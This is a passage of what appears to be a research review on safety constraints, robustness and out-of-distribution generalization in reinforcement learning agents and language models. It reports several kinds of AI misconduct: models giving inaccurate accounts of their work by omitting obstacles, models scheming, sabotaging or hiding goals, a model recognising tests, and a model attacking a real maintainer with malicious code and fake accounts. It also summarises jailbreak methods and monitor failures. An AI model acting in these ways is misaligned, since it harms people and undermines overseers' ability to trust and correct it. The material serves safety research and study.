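The safety requirements were time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either on new patients. Time in range for these seven fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. For CPO, time outside the healthy range rose from about 3.1 to 5.6 hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did not meet both requirements even on the training patient, so its small gain on new patients is not evidence about generalization.

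Training on one patient makes the test severe because, in the terms of the scenario approach, the designer has sampled a single condition, which guarantees almost nothing about the next one. Part of the gap may also be because the other patients are harder to control, which could only be checked by training policies on those patients.

The results also do not directly show that the policies broke the limit they trained with, because the algorithms limited a cost computed mainly from glucose levels and their rate of change, while the test used clinical measures. Kwon, Lamp and Feng report that the cost and the clinical measures are correlated. The reward mostly measures how much an action lowers predicted risk, so an agent that gets worse at its task in this simulator also becomes less safe. The experiment therefore can't separate a loss of skill from a failure to stay within a limit.

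### A shield that forecasts glucose

To restore safety without retraining, the researchers put a filter called a shield between the policy and the patient. At each step, the shield pairs the policy's most probable insulin doses with every meal size and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It makes an action less probable if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold somewhat under 180 mg/dL.

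The shield discourages such actions without forbidding them. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from an action's score before converting the scores to probabilities. If the policy gives a dangerous action a probability of 90% and the alternatives are safe, a penalty of 5 lowers this to 5.7%, and 10 lowers it to 0.04%. A separate rule recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin whenever glucose is under 60 mg/dL. Between 60 and 80, the shield does not use the forecasts, because small forecast errors in that range made it overreact.

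The paper's highlighted gains of 13 to 14% are for strong baselines treating type 2 diabetes with a pump. PPO-Lag, which prices violations with a multiplier, gained 14.2 points of time in range and reached 93.0%. CPO, which restricts each training update to respect the constraint, gained 13.5 points and reached 95.1%. For the other two kinds of diabetes, both algorithms gained about 4.5 to 8 points. A separate evaluation that pooled all three kinds found gains of 5.6 points for PPO-Lag and 3.5 for CPO. The shield adds little to a poor policy, because it chooses among actions the policy already favours. PCPO gained at most 3 points for any kind of diabetes.

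Forecasting matters because the agent has to avoid both low and high glucose, and reducing one can increase the other. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also tried a shield with fixed rules, modelled on commercial insulin pumps. For CPO and type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%. The forecasting shield lowered both rates, to 5.5% and 0.2%.

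### Whether the shield solves the problem or moves it

The shield comes with a guarantee. Let $\hat G_\tau$ be the predicted glucose at time $\tau$ and $G_\tau$ the true value. Suppose that over the two-hour horizon

$$\Pr\Big[\max_\tau\big(\hat G_\tau-G_\tau\big)\le\varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

so the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield accepts only actions whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$, the true value stays above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=10$, the threshold is 80.

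The margin makes the constraint robust to prediction errors of up to 10 mg/dL. Keeping errors that small for a new patient is an OOD generalization problem for the predictor instead of the policy. In one evaluation, on additional simulated days, the predictor's root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL, less than half the margin. In another, which separated the patient groups, the average absolute error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. The theorem's condition limits only overestimates, so these averages do not prove that it fails, but they make it hard to believe that it holds for children with type 1.

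The shield therefore moves the generalization problem from the policy to the glucose predictor, where it is easier to manage. The predictor adjusts to each patient using their recent history, which provides information about the new conditions that was missing from the policy's training. Its errors show up within two hours, when the real glucose readings arrive, so nobody has to try a dangerous dose to find them. The shield can also help where its guarantee is doubtful, since most algorithms kept patients with type 1 diabetes in the healthy range for longer when they used it. However, that range is the same for every patient. If the right limit varied between patients, better forecasts would not reveal it.

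A margin can also follow the prediction error instead of staying fixed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built such a shield for simulated robots that avoid hazards while gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia vary between episodes. The agent cannot observe these values. A learned model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions and recomputes the weights from the robot's recent movements. The shield counts an action as safe only if

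$$\nu(\hat s_{t+1})-2L\,\Gamma_t>0,$$

where $\nu(\hat s_{t+1})$ is the predicted safety margin, $L$ limits how fast that margin can change, and $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error that the system updates from recent errors. If the floor becomes slippery and the predictions get worse, $\Gamma_t$ grows and the shield keeps the robot farther from hazards.

The hidden values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The test used values outside that range, as low as 0.15 or as high as 2.5, and more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training penalty on risky actions, balanced reward and violations better than six other algorithms, even though those six received the true hidden values. Two of them, CPO and Saute, also kept violations low in the new conditions but earned less reward, so a policy can stay within a limit when conditions change without a shield. One reason may be that these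 agents trained on a range of dynamics, while the diabetes policies trained on a single patient.

The accompanying theorem bounds the long-run rate of violations by $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds $\Gamma_t$, and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps without a safe action. With $\delta=2\%$, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists and 11.8% if $\bar\epsilon=0.1$. The theorem shows only that $\bar\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1, and if it is 1, the bound is 100%.

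### What a simulator can establish

Simulators let researchers test policies that would be too dangerous to try on patients, and compare the results with values that nobody could measure in a real body. A failure in simulation is also enough to refute the claim that meeting a limit in training ensures safety in new conditions.

Success in a simulator is weaker evidence. The new patients in the diabetes study have different parameters but follow the same equations as training patients with the same type of diabetes, and the predictor learned from the same simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. Their simulator also has safety rules, such as rejecting any insulin dose when measured glucose is below 70 mg/dL. In the main experiments, patients follow every recommendation that passes these rules. When patients followed only 75%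 of them, the shield still added 2.1 to 5.3 points for the seven algorithms that had worked in training. Real patients may also differ in ways the researchers did not anticipate.

### False observations

A policy can also break its limit when only the agent's observations change. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" in two tasks. In one, the robots earn reward for running fast between two boundaries and incur costs for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the other, they follow a circle that extends beyond the safe region. An attacker shifts each observed value by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

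There is a theoretical reason to expect agents trained under constraints to break them in new conditions. Suppose the limit on average cost is 10, a safe policy has a cost of 6, and a faster policy has a cost of 16. An agent that follows the faster policy in 40% of episodes has an average cost of exactly 10 and earns more reward than the safe policy. Whenever exceeding the limit would earn more reward, the best policy that can mix in this way has an average cost exactly at the limit, so any increase in cost breaks it.

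Attacks that raise reward are dangerous for the same reason. If an agent already earns the most reward the constraint allows, and false observations lead it to earn more, its new behaviour must violate the constraint.

Liu and colleagues therefore designed one attack to raise the agent's reward and another to raise its cost. The table shows how the reward-raising attack affected policies that had almost no violations without it. The last two columns show policies trained adversarially with the cost-raising attack.

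| Task | Reward, before → under attack | Cost, before → under attack | Reward without attack, after adversarial training | Cost under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 | 506 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 346 → 359 | 0.0 → 79 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant, run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car, circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 | 270 | 9.0 |
| Drone, circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 | 310 | 11.2 |
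| Ant, circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 | 122 | 9.0 |

Meeting the constraint in training gave little protection against the attack. In four of the six tasks, reward rose together with cost, so an engineer who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement. In the car and drone circle tasks, reward fell sharply as cost rose. The attack relies on learned estimates of future reward, which may have been poor in those tasks.

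An established attack that lowers the reward of ordinary agents mostly failed to increase constraint violations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack may keep the robots away from dangerous regions, for example by making a car slow down and stay within the speed limit. In the car's circle task, it increased violations less than random noise did. A robustness test that measures only lost reward can therefore miss the attacks that matter most for safety.

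Defences can also protect reward without preventing constraint violations. One established method protects reward well by making a policy's actions change less when its observations change. With this method, the ant in the running task earned a reward of 700 without an attack and 724 under the reward-raising attack, but its cost rose from 0.7 to 123. Training on random noise did not help the running car either, which still had a cost of 184 under attack.

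Adversarial training aimed at the constraint worked much better, as the table shows, but it reduced reward by between 10% and 56% when there was no attack. In theory, a policy that keeps its limit under the attack that raises cost the most keeps it under every attack of the same size. But in all six tasks, the policies trained against the cost-raising attack had higher costs under the reward-raising attack than under the cost-raising one, so the cost-raising attack was not finding the worst case.

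Smoothness does give some protection in principle. Suppose a change of size $\epsilon$ in the observation changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ (in total variation distance). One false observation then raises the expected discounted cost by at most

$$2L\epsilon\Big(p\,C+\frac{\gamma\,C}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $C$ is the largest cost per step, $p$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$, $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 10, when the total cost can never exceed 100. A sufficiently robust policy thus inherits a constraint guarantee for nearby observations, but meeting the constraint does not make a policy robust.

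### Running past the coin

The robots and the diabetes agents had an explicit cost for unsafe behaviour, and the designers knew what they wanted in the new conditions. An agent can also learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, where an agent's skills stop working, for instance because a change of contrast corrupts what it sees. In goal misgeneralization, the skills still work in the new conditions, but the agent uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

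Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game where the agent must jump over walls and gaps, avoid enemies and collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Plaut recounts in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the agent collects it about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the designers move the coin to a random place, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies.

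Better generalization of skill would not fix this, because a more skilful agent would reach the wall more reliably. The agent still avoids the enemies, which is something like respecting a constraint. Training rewarded this skill whichever goal the agent learned, because avoiding enemies helped it reach both the coin and the wall. But nothing in the training levels distinguished the coin from the wall, just as nothing in the kitchens without a vase showed whether vases matter.

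An agent could misgeneralize a constraint in the same way. If every hazard in training were red, an agent could satisfy the constraint perfectly by avoiding red objects, and might later drive into a grey hazard. Measuring constraint violations during training would not reveal the mistake.

A wrong goal can also be harmful in itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that should visit several locations in a particular order. In training, it sometimes has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow that partner. In the test, the researchers substitute a partner that visits the locations in the worst possible order, so the agent collects more penalties the better it follows.

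More varied training can help if it separates the intended goal from a substitute the agent could learn instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either too little diversity in training or a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a worst-case training objective to problems such as a maze where a mouse should reach some cheese and not the dish. Moving the walls or the mouse's starting point can make a maze harder, but if the cheese is on the dish, both goals still lead to the same place. An adversary searching for hard mazes can therefore expose the wrong goal only if it can also produce mazes where the cheese and the dish are apart.

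### Asking for help

If training cannot settle which goal is right, the agent could notice that something has changed and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor supplied its next move. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The experiment used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to ask.

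Five of the rules made the agent ask when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. These rules helped, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it encountered the coin. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat them. Two other rules applied Deep SVDD, a standard method for detecting unusual data, to either the game's images or the agent's internal representation of them. They did better than the first five, but only about as well as asking at random.

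To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. This would be impossible in a real deployment, but it shows what information is available. One system received the game's images and asked for help in 11.4% of steps with a visible coin and in none without one. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked in 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% without one. It asked mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The agent had apparently learned no representation of the coin, because in training it could succeed by running right, so a detector that relied on the agent's internal representation could not react to the coin's new position.

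In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. One of the two best rules was again to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Under this rule, the agent is more likely to have asked the longer a level lasts. With a probability of 1% per step, it has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 200 in 87%. If the agent collects the coin early, the level ends before the agent is likely to ask, but if it stands at the wall, the level continues until it asks.

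The other best rule used a simple uncertainty signal based on action probabilities. It may have done better than in the 2024 study because a late request is still useful if the mentor can go back for the coin. More sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and a method based on an ensemble of models, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors are usually built for. He also points out that asking late works in CoinRun only because running to the wall is harmless.

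In theory, an agent can stay safe by asking for help only occasionally. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may make mistakes they cannot undo. The algorithm eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that knowledge transfers between similar ones. In CoinRun, for example, two images that differ only in the position of the coin are almost identical pixel by pixel, but they can call for different moves. A similarity measure that distinguished them would have to reflect the importance of the coin, which the agent failed to learn.

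## Training experiments and safety tests on language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The finished model is adversarially robust if it still refuses when someone disguises a harmful request. It satisfies constraints if it keeps to stated rules, such as never deceiving the user, while helping as much as it can. It generalizes out of distribution if it behaves well on tasks that its fine-tuning did not cover.

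These properties are harder to tell apart in language models than in image classifiers. A harmful request written in an obscure code is an attack, an unfamiliar input and a chance to break a rule, so one improved score can look like progress on all three. The perturbation set is also vague, because an attacker may reword a request in any way that keeps its harmful intent. A model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless, so researchers measure both the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that it refuses). If attack success falls while over-refusal rises, the model may only have become more cautious.

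*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that refused every harmful request in a test. The test checked only the answer built from the most probable word at each step, but in use models often pick words at random according to their probabilities. The estimated probability of a harmful answer differed about a hundredfold between the four models.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

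In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails under attack. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. An attacker can exploit this conflict by adding harmless-looking demands about the answer's form that a refusal can't meet. The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may have learned to read encoded requests but not to refuse harmful ones.

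Competing objectives resemble a constraint satisfaction problem, and mismatched generalization is an out-of-distribution problem. On this account, adversarial robustness is not a third problem, because attackers succeed by finding failures of the other two kinds.

The resemblance to constraints comes from how developers combine the goals. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, which adds penalties for departing from the pretrained model. Safety then becomes a penalty weighed against other goals instead of a fixed limit. Suppose that answering a harmful request carries a penalty of 10, and refusing normally carries a penalty of 2 for neglecting the other goals. If an attacker's extra demands raise the penalty for refusing to 12, the model answers. Penalties can enforce a limit, as they do in DALE, but only on the kind of inputs that developers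 used to set them.

The table shows how often two models from 2023 gave a harmful answer to 32 requests, all taken or adapted from the companies' own safety tests.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Demands that rule out a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same demands, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Simple combination of both kinds | 56% | 66% |
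| Most elaborate combination | 94% | 81% |
| Whichever of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The two weaknesses seem to interact. The three parts of the simple combination worked on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests to Claude when used separately. Together they worked on 21, so there were at least four requests on which the combination worked but no single part did.

Training against one kind of attack did not protect against others. Claude resisted every attack based on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but remained vulnerable to other attacks. Greater capability also created new weaknesses. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the encoded requests only because it failed to understand 91% of them.

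Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data alone will not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalization, and they suggest a different remedy for each. Developers might have to build human values into pretraining to address competing objectives. Safety training would have to be as broad as the model's abilities to prevent mismatched generalization. The evidence for both explanations is indirect because the researchers could not see how the companies had trained the models.

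A later experiment supports the second explanation more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal training in English alone does not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering general performance. As in vision, diverse data helped with the kinds of variation it contained.

### Teaching a model the text of its rules

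OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model safety rules directly, whereas most safety training leaves the model to infer them from examples of good answers. Developers start with a model trained to reason step by step, without any safety data. They put the relevant safety rules in front of each prompt and collect answers in which the model's reasoning refers to those rules. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good answers, as judged by a second model that is given the rules.

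Reasoning before answering could help with more than one property. In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded request for help with evading the police. The model decodes it in its reasoning, finds the rule that applies, and refuses. Reasoning turns an unfamiliar input into a familiar one before the model applies the rule, which seems to be what fixing mismatched generalization requires.

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares o1, an early model trained this way, with GPT-4o. Higher scores are better in every row.

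| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 92.4% | 94% |
| Follows the system's instruction over the user's when they conflict | 68% | 78% |
| Tutor withholds a solution despite tricks | 33% | 95% |
| Keeps a password secret despite tricks by an app's developer | 69% | 96% |
| Avoids a banned phrase despite tricks by an app's developer | 82% | 70% |

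The first two rows show fewer harmful answers without more over-refusal, so extra caution can't explain the gain. The last two rows cover similar rules, but their results move in opposite directions, which makes it hard to speak of one general ability to keep rules. We also can't tell from this comparison how much deliberative alignment contributed, because o1 reasons before it answers, GPT-4o doesn't, and OpenAI had separately trained o1 on conflicts between instructions.

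Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that these tests used attacks designed for models that did not reason about rules, so new attacks might target the reasoning. He also argues that the method helps only within a fixed written framework. A model that reasons perfectly about its rules will still do the wrong thing where the rules are wrong or incomplete. The coffee robot would have the same problem if it had no rule about vases.

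### From a few training tasks to 26 tests

A follow-up experiment is easier to interpret because it compared the same models before and after training. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 and o4-mini a short set of rules against covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025; Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). One rule forbids exceptions for unfamiliar situations, and another requires the model to assume a violation when it is unsure. The training used a narrow set of tasks in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules.

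Different researchers built the 26 tests, which also covered sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that training a model on a constraint can help it satisfy that constraint in new tasks. The gain was much smaller in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measurements differ in method, but OpenAI does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

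One possible reason is that the models recognized the tests. After training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers edited such remarks out of o3's reasoning, covert actions became more common. These remarks are too rare to explain the whole improvement, since o3's rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, but a model might recognize a test without writing it down.

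The new behaviour mostly survived further training on capabilities such as coding, though o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research also reports that the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

### What the reasoning contributes

If models follow rules better because they reason about them, their reasoning should change what they do. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open models that reason before answering. A linear classifier could use a model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time.

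The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers from there. The answers agreed about as often as they would if 95% of them were the same decision. Switching the reasoning off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the decision, it improved either the attack success rate or the over-refusal rate, but not both in any model. It made three of the models more willing to answer and the fourth more willing to refuse.

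This does not contradict OpenAI's results. A model may decide early because the prompt is easy to judge, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to reason about rules could also improve its initial judgement of a request, and comparing the same model with and without reasoning would not detect that. However, Ri and colleagues also examined defences meant to make open models deliberate more. When these defences substantially reduced attacks, they mostly did so by increasing over-refusal.

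Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method more directly by training six small models on the safety reasoning of seven stronger ones. Stronger teachers did not always produce safer students, and weak teachers did a lot of damage. The largest student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

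When a student model gave a harmful answer, it often gave a safe one more than half the time if asked again. The harmful answers also had internal representations closer to those of the model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, from eight answers, the one whose representations were least like the original model's. This cut the success rate of three sets of attacks by a relative 28% to 35%, but lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 8% to 11%. The old behaviour had apparently survived alongside the new one, as one would expect if the objectives compete.

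### Trick questions as safety training

The experiments described so far used safety data for training. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on other data can make a model more robust. They used 72,000 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. (You have to drive, because the car needs to be there.) They gave a frozen copy of the model a hint about the trick, and trained the original to match the copy's word probabilities without seeing the hint.

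Some models then went through ordinary safety training on 5,000 requests without jailbreaks, half of them harmful and half merely sensitive. The table averages the results over three open models, and the attack column also averages over three sets of attacks.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 4.3% | 77.2% |
| Trick questions | 52.8% | 2.8% | 76.2% |
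| Safety data | 53.3% | 6.9% | 76.0% |
| Trick questions, then safety data | 41.4% | 8.5% | 76.3% |

On average, the trick questions reduced attack success about as much as the safety data did, and they lowered over-refusal, which the safety data raised. Adding trick questions before the safety data reduced attack success by 12 points more than safety data alone. Over-refusal rose by at most 2 points, or five of the 250 harmless prompts.

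This is the clearest case among these experiments of a different skill transferring to adversarial robustness, but the evidence has gaps. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. About 1% of the trick questions touched on safety, and they did not repeat the training without those questions. They also changed the data and the training method together, so an equal amount of practice on ordinary questions might have had some of the same effect. When they started from a stronger safety method, the trick questions lowered attack success by only 2.4 points, from 17.4% to 15.1%.

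Judging by the models' written reasoning, practice on trick questions seems to have helped by teaching them to give a safety rule priority, rather than to see through disguises. Among models with safety training, those that had practised on trick questions identified the real request about as often as those that hadn't, with differences of at most 2 points. But they were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before starting to plan a harmful answer. Giving the rule priority is closer to constraint satisfaction than to recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

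The paper's theory concerns recognition. In a simplified linear model, a disguise that changes the surface of a request by an amount $\rho$ moves the model's internal representation by at most

$$\rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}}+L\sin\alpha\right].$$

The angle $\alpha$ is zero if the trick questions varied in the same ways as the disguise, and 90 degrees if they varied in none of them. $\mathcal{E}$ is the error on trick questions, $\kappa$ and $\mu$ measure how varied those questions were, and $L$ is the model's sensitivity to kinds of change they didn't cover. Suppose the factor multiplying $\cos\alpha$ is 0.1 and $L=1$. With full coverage, the bound is $0.1\rho$. At 30 degrees, the trick questions still cover three quarters of the squared change, but the bound rises to $0.59\rho$. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. The formula agrees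 with the results on images in one respect, because it guarantees protection only against changes like those in training.

An instruction can also improve safety without training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told agents in simulated tool-use tasks that they could quit if continuing seemed risky. Averaged over 12 models, safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. As in CoinRun, an agent that can stop does not need to know the right action in an unfamiliar case, but it must notice the risk. In these tasks, no attacker was trying to keep the agent from noticing it.

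### Rules that training does not demonstrate

Developers can't show a model every rule in every situation, so it must be able to follow rules it wasn't trained on. The simplest test of this ability uses rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a requirement to mention a certain word three times. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that most models had become good at the few kinds of constraint in a popular benchmark but did much worse on new kinds. Reinforcement learning on a wider variety of constraints improved performance on the 58 new kinds in their own benchmark, IFBench, so models can learn some general skill at following constraints. However, these tests state the rule in the prompt and give the model no incentive to break it.

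In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, where a model must remember its rules and follow them even when doing so reduces profit. Alignment midtraining trains the model on documents about the desired principles between pretraining and fine-tuning, similar to the remedy Wei and colleagues suggested for competing objectives. In the experiment, a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a seven-clause charter or by picking the cheapest ship to maximize profit.

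The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that included many documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. The same ambiguity led the CoinRun agent to learn the wrong goal, but this model had also been trained on documents about the intended goal. When the charter and profit favoured different ships in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

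The effect was fragile. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the clauses, and its stated preference for rules over profit was about as strong as before, so asking it about either would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also varied how much more the compliant ships cost. The model trained on ambiguous examples kept to the charter even as the extra cost grew, but after the 2% change, the model complied less and less. The first model treated the charter much like a limit, while the second treated breaking it as a penalty that a large enough profit could outweigh.

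In another version, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. Models learned those five whether or not they had first been trained on documents about the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time with that earlier training and 19% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them.

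The training method also mattered. In a third model, midtraining raised compliance by 34% when followed by ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The ships and rules are fictional, and Baines and colleagues note that companies may use better versions of the technique. Still, the experiments change one factor at a time, and they show that a model can know a rule without endorsing it, or endorse it without following it.

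### Broad effects of narrow training

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples mentioned neither. This suggests that seemingly unrelated behaviours may share an internal cause, so one repair could fix several failures.

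Apollo Research similarly reports that training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor also made it take more covert actions unrelated to that goal. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the hidden goal, though the model still acted on it in some cases under further probing.

Researchers disagree about the cause. A team at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made models misaligned and weakening it reduced misalignment, so the training may switch the model to a different persona. Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour in code alone. A third possibility is that any such fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier safety training.

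The controls in the original study count against the third explanation. Training on the same insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the effect depends on the intention that the examples imply. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, while a model trained to accept such requests was much less misaligned in other ways. Resistance to harmful requests and good conduct elsewhere can therefore fail separately.

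The three problems are not completely separate. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models that developers have trained never to refuse. Several of these models showed emergent misalignment, validated users' delusions, or responded poorly to an instruction to be harmless. Simple training against refusals often led to many of the same failures.

A monitor trained on some of these failures should recognize the rest if they all look alike. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls. With a threshold that kept false alarms rare, the classifiers caught on average only 39% of the conversations with these failures.

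The researchers then added detectors that flag any conversation unlike the training data, whether or not it looks harmful. This raised the share of failures caught to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. Treating attacks, rule-breaking and strange situations alike as out-of-distribution inputs therefore has some value, but the combined system still missed more than half of the failures. Such detectors may also raise false alarms on harmless conversations that are unfamiliar, such as those in a language missing from the training data.

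### Reports on released models

Companies' reports on new models cover more capable systems than most of the experiments above, but they give weaker evidence about causes. Successive models usually differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning and general ability, and often in how readily they recognize that they are being tested. If a new model resists attacks better and also breaks fewer rules, any of these differences could have caused both improvements. The reports also often compare a new model with only one or two predecessors, whereas the surveys of image classifiers could compare hundreds of networks and adjust for ordinary accuracy.

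When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. The results are evidence that good conduct isn't a single quality that rises or falls as a whole, but they don't show which change in training caused either trend.

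An experiment that changes only what a model is told supports a firmer conclusion. In a July 2026 test with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later replayed the scenario and in some runs told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

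Ignorance of the harm is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the attacks. Like the model that quoted the charter and then chose profit, this one could apply a standard when asked about it and still break it while pursuing a task. That looks more like a failure to satisfy a constraint than a failure to understand an unfamiliar situation, though the unusual setting may have contributed. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to a target they believe is real.

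## What the evidence means for dividing up alignment research

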